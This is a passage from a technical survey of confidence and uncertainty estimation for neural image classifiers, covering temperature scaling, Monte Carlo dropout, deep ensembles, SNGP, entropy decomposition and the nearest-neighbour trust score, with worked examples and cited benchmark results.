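Kalita and Singh found both overconfidence and underconfidence on CIFAR-10. A fully trained final layer had an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.921, while another, stopped after 50 training steps, had an average confidence of 0.255 and an accuracy of 0.79. On photographs with added noise, the average confidence of 14 networks exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that modern networks are overconfident. Anyone who wants to use MSP as a probability has to measure its calibration for the particular network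 and the kind of images it will classify.

### Temperature can reorder answers

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each image, but it can change the order of the images. Here are two images from a three-class problem:

| Logits | MSP at *T* = 1 | MSP at *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.99991 |
| 2, 0.3, −5 | 0.845 | 0.99980 |

At *T* = 1 the second image ranks higher because its top class has only one serious rival, while the first image's has two. Lowering the temperature makes the closest rival matter more, and the second image's rival is closer (a gap of 1.7 against 2). Below a temperature of about 0.43, the first image ranks higher.

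As the temperature *T* approaches zero, ranking by MSP becomes ranking by the logit margin. At very high temperatures, it becomes ranking by the gap between the top logit and the average logit. With two classes, these rankings agree because MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. Kalita and Singh write that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of MSP unchanged, but this is true in general only for two classes. In their experiments the effect was tiny, with an average AUROC of 0.951 instead of 0.950 on one dataset and no visible difference on the others.

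Extreme temperatures have a larger effect. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) tested CLIP, a network that labels images by comparing them with written class names. On ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, raising the temperature from 1 to 1,000 lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.794 to 0.705. The predicted labels, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same.

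Reordering answers by a different confidence score can also help. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 ImageNet networks, some of which were accurate but very bad at ranking their answers. For one, EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold could bring the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. Their remedy subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by the square root of the sum of their squares, and takes the largest as the score. For the "7", the average logit is 1, so the logits become 4, 2, 1 and seven values of −1. The sum of their squares is 28, so the score is 4/√28, or 0.76. Multiplying all the original logits by ten would not change the score.

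In practice they also use a few labelled images to tune how they measure the size. After this change, EfficientNet-V2-XL could answer 55% of the images with a 2% error rate. Its logits already contained the information needed to rank its answers. Across the 84 networks, the quality of the accepted answers then depended almost entirely on each network's accuracy.

### Far from the training data

No temperature can fix what happens to many networks far outside their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence there almost always approaches 1. A ReLU is the operation that replaces a negative total with zero, as in the hidden units of the small digit network. The argument goes as follows:

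1. Each ReLU either passes its total on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the network is just a chain of weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the input (plus a constant).
2. A network has finitely many units, so the possible inputs divide into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, each with its own linear formula.
3. Now multiply an input *x* by a growing number α, which moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back. With finitely many regions to cross, it must eventually stay in one for good.
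4. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes *k* and *j* is α(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ)·*x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ), where the *v*'s and *a*'s are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the winning class and every other one grows in proportion to α.
5. Softmax turns these growing gaps into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.2 for each unit of distance. Ignoring the constants, the confidence is 0.88 at a distance of 10 and 0.99995 at 50. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the confidence still reaches the same values, but at twice the distance.

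Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't go infinitely far and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues found that, with an MNIST network, multiplying the pixels of random noise images by 1.5 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence. After they brought the values back into the valid range, 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence.

They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. This lowered the average confidence of an MNIST network on pictures of clothing from 0.65 to 0.24, although its error rate on digits rose from 0.51% to 0.66%. The factor by which noise had to be multiplied to produce 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵. The network still became overconfident far enough from the training data, as the theorem requires.

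### What these scores take for granted

Accepting answers based on a logit score assumes that the training labels are correct and that new images resemble the training images. Neither the logits nor the scores check the labels, and a network trained on swapped labels can become confident in the swapped answers. If the held-out labels are swapped in the same way, temperature scaling will make the network's confidence match how often it agrees with the wrong labels.

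Honest disagreement about labels causes a milder problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard calibration methods assume one correct label per image. If six of ten people read a digit as "7" and four as "1", the recorded label is "7", and a network can be rewarded for being more certain than the readers were. The paper instead fits the confidence to the spread of people's answers, which does not require retraining the network.

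Confidence scores can also be misleading when new images resemble the training images but some classes have become more common. Kalita and Singh studied this with retinal scans from the OCTMNIST dataset. In the training set, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina), but in the test set each of the four classes made up 25%. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans.

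If each class still looks the same and only the frequencies change, the network's probabilities can be corrected by adding ln(new frequency / old frequency) to each class's logit. Suppose the network gives a scan 0.8 for "normal" and 0.2 for "drusen". The correction multiplies these by their frequency ratios, 25/47 and 25/8, and rescaling then gives "drusen" about 0.6. Across the OCTMNIST networks, this raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. The correction requires the new frequencies, and using estimates from unlabelled scans helped less.

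An attacker can make confidence an unreliable sign of correctness. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel by at most 2/255 to cause errors, and the AUROC of MSP for separating clean images from attacked ones was 0.37, which means the attacked images usually had higher confidence.

Some errors are confident even without tampering or a change in the images. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet test, a threshold on MSP that kept 95% of CLIP's right answers also accepted 73% of its wrong ones. Neural networks can rely on features that happened to accompany a class in training, and such a feature can produce a large logit margin for the wrong class. The final layer also discards information along some directions in the penultimate features, so no calculation on the logits can recover it.

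### Training a separate confidence output

ConfidNet adds a module that predicts whether the classifier's answer is right. The module takes the classifier's internal features as input, so it can use information that the logits have lost. But it has few errors to learn from, because a classifier with a 2% error rate makes only about 20 errors in every 1,000 held-out images.

Its later record is mixed. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, it had better AUROC but slightly worse AURC. Other methods train the classifier and a confidence output together. Cattelan and Silva report a 2023 finding that, for several of these methods, discarding the confidence output after training and using the same network's MSP gave better results. The training had improved the classifier, but the extra output was not the best measure of its confidence.

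## Uncertainty from a distribution over predictions

Training produces one set of weights for a network, but other weights may fit the training data about as well and give different answers for a new image. Some methods therefore compute several predictions for each image. Their average gives a label and a confidence, and disagreement among them is a further reason to doubt the label.

### Averaging over plausible weights

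The Bayesian approach begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights chosen before training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data *D* to give a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction for an input *x* is an average over the posterior:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

Suppose only three settings of the weights were plausible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a smudged digit, they give "7" softmax outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. The average, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. A network that used only the most plausible setting would have a confidence of 0.9. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the average depends less on the other settings.

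Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the approximations. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that follow the true posterior if it runs long enough, but needs much more computation. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of an already trained network, often for the final layer only. Most practical methods then replace the integral with a plain average over a few sampled networks.

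### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train one network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run each new image through it *T* times, with a different random set of units at zero each time.
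3. Average the *T* softmax outputs and measure how much they vary.

Gal and Ghahramani show that dropout training amounts to a form of variational inference, in which each random pattern of zeros acts as a sample of the weights. The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, and it stores only one set of weights. It needs *T* forward passes instead of one, but they can run in parallel.

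As a demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an MNIST "1" step by step and ran each of the 12 images through a network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". For the images in the middle, the softmax outputs varied so widely between passes that Gal and Ghahramani recommend asking a person for the label.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several complete networks, typically five, instead of thinning one. The networks share a training set but start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. At test time, each network classifies the image, and the ensemble averages their softmax outputs. The original method also includes optional training on slightly altered images.

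Other kinds of ensemble often give each member a random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks generally benefit from more data.

An ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and *M* times as much storage. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Lower error alone can give an ensemble a better AURC than a single network, even if the ensemble ranks its answers no better.

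Networks trained from different starting weights tend to end up in separate regions of low training error, with regions of high error between them. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this as the usual explanation for why ensembles work well. Dropout and most variational methods stay close to one solution, so they miss disagreements between very different solutions.

Some ensembles reduce computation by sharing most of their weights, which can remove the disagreement they are meant to measure. In BatchEnsemble, for example, all members share the same weight matrices, with a small adjustment for each member. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding that its members made nearly identical predictions and detected unfamiliar inputs poorly.

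### Single-pass substitutes

Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) is meant to provide similar information with one network. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) replace the final layer of an ordinary network with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with the distance between the image's features and those of the training images. They also limit how much each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, where each block adds its output to its input, this limit prevents very different images from getting nearly identical features.

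The final layer then produces a mean and a variance for each logit, and the prediction is the softmax output averaged over that distribution of logits. Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with ten dropout passes and an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10. They tested on two sets of unfamiliar images, one of house numbers and one from CIFAR-100. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a score separates the unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images (higher is better).

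| Method | Time per image | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.91 ms | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.10 ms | 96.0% | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.832 |
| Deep ensemble | 38.10 ms | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| SNGP | 6.25 ms | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

SNGP was best at detecting unfamiliar images and took about a sixth of the ensemble's time, while the ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration. Dropout helped detect images of house numbers but not the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like CIFAR-10. The comparison may favour SNGP somewhat, because Liu and colleagues chose an uncertainty measure they had found to work better for distance-aware networks.

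Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti and colleagues) also uses a single pass. It fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class and treats low density at a new image's features as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty with softmax entropy. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the reliability of such methods depends on the network and training procedure. Evidential networks also need only one pass, because they directly output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities.

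### Splitting the entropy

A set of predictions contains more information than its average. The usual way to extract it is to split the entropy of the average prediction into two parts. If *p*₁, …, *p*_M are the members' predictions, *p̄* is their average and *H* is entropy, then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*.

The total entropy on the left measures all the uncertainty about the label. The mean member entropy is meant to measure the aleatoric part, since it is high when each member is unsure. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is meant to measure the epistemic part, and it equals the average drop in uncertainty about the label if we learned which member to believe.

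Here are two sets of predictions from three members with two classes, "7" and "1". Entropy is in bits, so an even split between the two classes has an entropy of 1.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

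In the second row, the entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.469 bits, so the mean entropy is (0.469 + 0.469 + 1)/3 = 0.646 bits and the mutual information is 0.354 bits. The MSP of the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit in both rows, so neither distinguishes them.

If the average prediction is well calibrated, either answer has a 50% chance of being right, so Chow's rule gives the same decision for both. But the difference matters when deciding whether to collect more training data. The first set suggests that the digit is ambiguous and that a person might not be able to read it either. The second suggests that the networks haven't learned enough about digits of that kind, which more training examples of them might fix.

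### Tests on damaged and unfamiliar inputs

The best-known test of these methods on changed inputs dates from 2019. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared them on images, text and advertising data. They damaged photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of severity. Each ensemble had ten members, and dropout used 128 passes. These are the median calibration errors over the 80 combinations:

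| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Dropout and ensembles had similar median calibration errors on CIFAR-10, but ensembles did better on severely damaged photographs. The upper quartile of calibration error was 0.174 for dropout and 0.110 for ensembles. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better on heavily damaged photographs, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. Five members gave most of the improvement.

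On ImageNet, dropout improved calibration, bringing confidence closer to accuracy, but slightly worsened the Brier score, a broader measure of the quality of the probabilities. The median Brier score (lower is better) was 0.733 for the single network, 0.754 for dropout and 0.667 for the ensemble.

The ranking of methods also depended on the data. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. For predicting advertisement clicks, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097. In their test on DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct, even with the best method.

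Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but they cite evidence from later studies that an ensemble's advantage shrinks once its individual members are properly calibrated, and that methods needing less compute can provide much of the same benefit.

The largest output of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the members' largest outputs, so averaging either lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. It also usually raises accuracy. Both effects improve calibration when the networks are overconfident, but they can worsen it when the networks are underconfident, like the ConvNeXt network that Hekler and colleagues tested. An ensemble of such networks may need a temperature below 1 to raise its confidence.

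### Does the split work in practice?

If mutual information measured only epistemic uncertainty, it should detect unfamiliar images better than mean member entropy does. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, using EfficientNet image networks in four sizes from 4 million to 41 million weights. They trained ensembles and dropout networks on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or MNIST and used images from the other three classes as the unfamiliar ones.

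Larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images, but mutual information fell to about 20% of their total entropy. Mean member entropy, which is supposed to be the aleatoric part of the total, often detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information did. Adding members to an ensemble of the smallest networks improved detection with both measures and increased the share of mutual information, but did not clearly make the two measures easier to tell apart.

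*Position*, the 2025 paper on competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty, reports a similar overlap, with aleatoric and epistemic estimates almost perfectly correlated for an ensemble on ImageNet. It also describes evidence that the two performed about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images, the task meant for epistemic estimates, and at predicting disagreement between human labellers, the task meant for aleatoric ones.

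The overlap may depend on how the network was trained. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the rank correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 for several kinds of method. In the paper's own experiments, the correlation was 0.985 with a pretrained network but only 0.312 with one trained from scratch. The paper also cites a finding that deep ensembles separated the two parts best, although no method fully succeeded.

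Some of the overlap comes from the arithmetic. Suppose four of five ensemble members give (1, 0) and the fifth gives (0.9, 0.1). The average is (0.98, 0.02), and its entropy is 0.141 bits. The mean member entropy is 0.469/5 = 0.094 bits, which leaves 0.048 bits for mutual information. All the doubt comes from one member that differs from the others, yet the split counts two-thirds of it as aleatoric. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other five predictions with the same total entropy could have higher mutual information.

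They show that along the boundary of this impossible region, mean member entropy is at most log(2)/*N* for *N* members, or 0.2 bits for five. With 50 members, 49 at (1, 0) and one at (0.9, 0.1), mutual information makes up 55% of the total, compared with 34% with five. Large networks tend to make very confident predictions, so this limit affects many of their answers. Christensen and colleagues say the limit explains only part of the fall in mutual information. Another proposed explanation is that a large network already averages over many smaller networks internally, so separately trained copies disagree less.

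### Objections to mutual information itself

Adding more members would not solve every problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises a formal argument that mutual information lacks properties a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, such as being highest under complete ignorance.

If complete ignorance about whether an image is a "7" or a "1" means that every probability of "7" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), the mean entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If instead half the plausible models are certain of "7" and the other half are certain of "1", the mutual information is 1 bit, even though there is less ignorance in one respect, since all the models agree that the image is not ambiguous.

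Mutual information can also be tiny when members predict different labels with low confidence. For two members with predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, over all pairs of members. For the earlier set of (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), this average is 0.85 bits, compared with a mutual information of 0.35 bits. But the divergence becomes infinite if one member assigns zero probability to a class and another does not. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit but is less sensitive to disagreement.

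*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* instead uses the variance of the predictions for each label, which avoids the formal objections. None of these measures can detect disagreement that is absent from the predictions.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the split is accurate. The condition is that, among all inputs to which a model assigns the same distribution of predictions, the true label probabilities also follow that distribution. The mean entropy of the predictions then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. Ordinary calibration does not establish this condition, because it checks only the average prediction.

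### When agreement is misleading

Members of an ensemble can agree because they have all made the same mistake, so their agreement is not always a good reason to trust the answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave letters of the alphabet to an ensemble trained on MNIST digits. The members agreed most strongly on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

The ImageNet results suggest that shared errors are common. If ten networks with a 22% error rate made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be wrong at most about 5% of the time. The actual ensemble's error rate was 18.7%. Averaging can cancel differences between the networks, but not errors that come from their common training data or design.

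Ensembles can be useful even if their members' errors aren't independent. In the experiment with letters, the entropy of the average prediction rose as members were added, much faster than with extra dropout passes. This improvement is weaker evidence about inputs farther from the training data. On simple two-dimensional problems, Liu and colleagues found that both ensembles and dropout gave low uncertainty to points far from any training example, because their uncertainty depended mainly on distance from the boundary between the classes. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to every member of a ReLU ensemble, so if all members pick the same class far from the data, their average confidence approaches 1 too.

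### Is it really a posterior?

A more specific weakness of dropout is that the spread of its predictions need not narrow with more training data, as a true posterior normally would. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the logit for "7" when it is on, and dropout turns it off half the time. Its contribution has a standard deviation of 1, whether the network learned that weight from a thousand images or a million. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, so dropout is hard to regard as one if nobody tunes its rate to the data.

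The trained weights depend on the data, however, and can partly compensate for the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks to predict carbon dioxide levels from about 200 measurements, with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The uncertainties differed at first but were almost the same by the end of training. This result answers part of the objection, but Gal and Ghahramani did not vary the amount of data, so it doesn't show that the spread shrinks as it should when data is added. Later methods learn the dropout rate during training.

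An approximation that takes little computation can be far from the true posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a study that used very computationally intensive sampling to produce a reference posterior and found that less intensive methods often differed from it substantially. Some researchers defend ensembles as a rough average over several separate regions of the posterior. Others don't require a Bayesian interpretation; *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), for example, takes a frequentist view.

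For someone who has to accept or reject answers, how well a method performs on labelled test images matters more than how closely it approximates the true posterior. Even the exact posterior would not guarantee reliable uncertainty, because it depends on the prior and on the assumption that some setting of the network's parameters describes the data correctly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that exact Bayesian averaging can still fail when the inputs change.

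### Bad labels

Every member of a standard deep ensemble trains on the same labels, so adding members doesn't protect against swapped 6 and 9 labels. More dropout passes don't help either, because they all use weights learned from those labels. Even an exact posterior wouldn't help unless the model allowed for corrupted labels.

Scattered labelling errors may be easier to notice than consistently swapped labels, because they give similar images conflicting labels, which can make the predictions less certain. To look for consistent errors, one could train ensemble members on labels from separate sources and check where they disagree. Each member would have fewer examples unless several sources labelled the whole dataset, and errors common to all the sources would remain.

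### Complexity, interpretation and correctness

In the paper that introduced NetTrustScore, Wong and colleagues object that many uncertainty estimates are complex, are hard to interpret, and ignore whether the answer is correct. They add that many of the methods return distributions and work only with Bayesian neural networks.

The objection about complexity is partly right. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ten dropout passes took about seven times as long as a single network, and an ensemble of ten took almost ten times as long. Deep ensembles are slow but simple, because they just average the predictions of ordinary networks. They were already several years old when Wong and colleagues wrote. SNGP avoids most of the extra running time, but it requires changes to the network and its training.

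How easy a score is to interpret depends on which number the method reports. The averaged softmax output for the chosen label is no harder to interpret than MSP, and anyone with labelled images can check its calibration. A mutual information of 0.35 bits is much less informative to a doctor or postal worker, because it isn't a chance of error and its possible range depends on the number of classes and members. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, notes that comparing methods is also difficult because Bayesian models often use mutual information while ensembles use variance.

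The third objection rests on a confusion between computing a score and testing it. No score for a new image can use the correct label, but researchers can use labelled images to check whether uncertain answers are more often wrong, as Ovadia and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues say that other measures of confidence could replace the softmax outputs in question-answer trust, so an ensemble's average probability could be used in their formula.

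## The nearest-neighbour trust score

The nearest-neighbour trust score uses labelled examples to measure trust, whereas MSP, dropout and ensembles use the outputs of one or more networks. It compares the network's answer with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. Jiang and colleagues designed the score to work with any trained classifier. It needs only the predicted label, not the classifier's confidence or internal workings.

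### Removing outliers from each class

One odd training example can mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier. If someone labelled a training 7 as "1" by mistake, new 7s that resemble it will seem to lie close to the class "1". The first of the two algorithms tries to remove such examples:

1. Take all the training examples that have the same label.
2. For each one, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains *k* of these examples, counting the example itself.
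3. Drop the fraction α of examples with the largest radii, and repeat for every class.

An example with a large radius has few neighbours with the same label. Suppose a class has five examples, each described by a single number: 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.0. With *k* = 2, the radius is the distance to the nearest other example, which is 0.1 for the first four and 1.6 for the last. If α is 0.2, the algorithm drops one example in five, which here is 3.0.

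Jiang and colleagues fixed *k* at 10 and chose α for each dataset by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on parts of the training data. They found the results were not very sensitive to either number. The filtering doesn't involve the classifier, so the same filtered examples work for any classifier with the same classes.

### Dividing the distances

The second algorithm measures the distance from the new image to the nearest remaining example of each class, and computes

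score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

Suppose an image is at a distance of 2 from the nearest 7, 4 from the nearest 1 and 5 from the nearest 9, with all other digits farther away. The score depends on which label the network gives:

| Network's answer | Distance to predicted class | Distance to nearest other class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
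| 7 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

A score above 1 means that the nearest-neighbour classifier agrees with the network, a score below 1 means that it disagrees, and a score of 1 is a tie. Here the image lies twice as far from the 1s as from the 7s, so the nearest-neighbour classifier would answer "7". The network's answer, "1", therefore scores 0.5, which is a reason to doubt that answer.

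The filtering can greatly change the score. If it had not removed the mislabelled 7 from the 1s, and that 7 lay at a distance of 1 from this image, the correct answer "7" would score 1/2 instead of 2.

The score has no upper limit. An exact copy of a training example has a distance of zero to its own class, which makes the ratio infinite or undefined. The examples used to compute the score therefore can't also be used to test it.

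### What the main theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem (Theorem 4) that links the score to the Bayes-optimal classifier. In the theorem, each class has a true high-density region, which is what remains after removing the sparsest part of the class's distribution. The filtered training examples estimate that region.

The most important assumption is about the margin between classes. There must be some number γ such that, whenever an input's distance to the region of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the region of another, the nearer class is more probable. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the distances to the true regions are known exactly. The argument is then short:

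- If the score is below 0.8, some other class is less than 0.8 times as far away as the predicted class. That class is more probable, so the Bayes-optimal classifier would not give the network's answer.
- If the score is above 1/0.8, or 1.25, the predicted class is less than 0.8 times as far away as every other class. It is therefore the most probable class, and the Bayes-optimal classifier would agree with the network.
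- Between 0.8 and 1.25, there is no guarantee either way.

In practice the measured distances contain errors, because the training examples only approximate the regions. Suppose the measured distances are 4 to the nearest other class and 2 to the predicted class, which gives a score of 2. If each distance could be wrong by up to 0.5, the true distances could be as close as 3.5 and 2.5. The true ratio would still be at least 1.4, which is enough for the guarantee. If each could be wrong by up to 1, both true distances could be 3, so a measured score of 2 would not be enough.

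The theorem also requires that each class lie mostly on or near a smooth surface, that its region not be arbitrarily thin, and that its density fall off at the region's edge neither too abruptly nor too gradually. With enough training data, the guarantee then holds with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once, including a network trained on the same examples that define the score. But the amount of data needed depends on unknown properties of the classes, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate a safe threshold for a particular dataset.

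The trust score relies heavily on the margin assumption, which can fail. For example, distances don't reflect how common each class is, so a scan may lie closer to the region for a rare disease than to the region for healthy patients, yet still be more likely to come from a healthy patient.

Even when all the assumptions hold, an answer with a high score can be wrong, because the nearer class may be only slightly more probable than the other. Suppose 51% of the people who write a certain stroke mean 7 and 49% mean 1, and the stroke lies twice as close to the 7s. The answer "7" gets a score of 2 and matches the Bayes-optimal answer, but it is wrong 49% of the time.

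If an image lies where two classes overlap, its true distance to both is zero, so the true ratio is undefined. The measured score then depends on which class happens to have a slightly closer training example.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

The guarantee is useful only if the training examples cover each class region closely. With points 0.1 apart, it takes about 10 to cover a line of length 1, about 100 to cover a square with sides of that length, and about 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube.

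An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and good coverage would be impossible if digits could vary freely in all of them. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, width and thickness. The number of independent ways the data can vary is its intrinsic dimension. A curve is one-dimensional even when it winds through a 784-dimensional space, so covering it takes about as many points as covering a straight line of the same length.

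Jiang and colleagues prove bounds on the distance between the filtered examples and the true region. With *n* examples in *D* dimensions, one term in the bound shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(2*D*)). If the data lie on a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension *d*, the same algorithm achieves a bound with *d* in place of *D*, and it does not need *d* as an input. This is because the algorithm uses only the distances between nearby examples, and a smooth surface is almost flat over short distances.

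Halving this term takes 2²ᴰ times as many examples, which is about 10⁴⁷² times as many for *D* = 784, about a million times for an intrinsic dimension of 10, and 16 times for an intrinsic dimension of 2. These are upper bounds, and the actual error may shrink faster. Low intrinsic dimension makes the problem much easier but not necessarily easy, since MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit.

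The result also holds when a fraction η of the examples is noise scattered through all *D* dimensions, provided that the filter removes a larger fraction α. Scattered examples are sparse in a high-dimensional space, so few of them have close neighbours and the filter finds them easily. However, Jiang and colleagues set α to zero in their experiments on image datasets, so the theorem as stated does not cover those experiments.

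### Better results on small datasets

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used to compare classifiers. On each dataset they trained a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a logistic regression. They averaged the results over 20 runs. In each run they randomly split the data in half, built the score on one half and tested it on the other.

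The first test measured what share of the answers scoring above each cutoff was correct. The second measured what share of the lowest-scoring answers was wrong. The nearest-neighbour trust score did consistently better on both tests than the classifier's own confidence. Raising the cutoff on the trust score generally made the accepted answers more accurate, but raising the cutoff on confidence sometimes did not.

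The score also did better than a ratio that ignores the classifier's answer and compares only the distances to the two nearest classes. For the image in the table above, that ratio would be the same whether the network answered "7", "1" or "9". It can show that an image lies near a boundary between classes, but not that the network has chosen the wrong class.

The comparison slightly favours the trust score because Jiang and colleagues chose α by how well the score detected errors on the training data, while the classifier's confidence had no comparable tuning. This probably doesn't explain the gains, since α made little difference.

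Jiang and colleagues trained a network on a small dataset of digits. With longer training, the network improved, and the nearest-neighbour trust score outperformed the network's confidence by a smaller margin.

A two-class example shows why this is likely to happen. Suppose the nearest-neighbour classifier is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the network's. If the network is right 80% of the time, the two disagree on 23% of inputs, and the network is wrong in 83% of those disagreements. If the network is right 98% of the time, it is wrong in only 28% of disagreements, so most disagreements with the weaker nearest-neighbour classifier are false alarms.

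### Little or no gain on images

On the larger datasets, the networks had accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN (house-number digits cropped from street photographs), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. The nearest-neighbour trust score gave little or no improvement over the network's confidence on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as "essentially a negative result" and put its chart in an appendix. The CIFAR-100 result shows that the score needs informative distances to help, even when the network makes many errors.

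Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, the paper that introduced ConfidNet, repeated the comparison with the original code. CamVid, the last dataset in the table, consists of street scenes in which the network has to label every pixel. These are the AUROCs for misclassification detection:

| Dataset | Network | MSP | Nearest-neighbour trust score |
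|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 0.932 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.857 | 0.842 |
| CamVid | SegNet | 0.844 | 0.683 |

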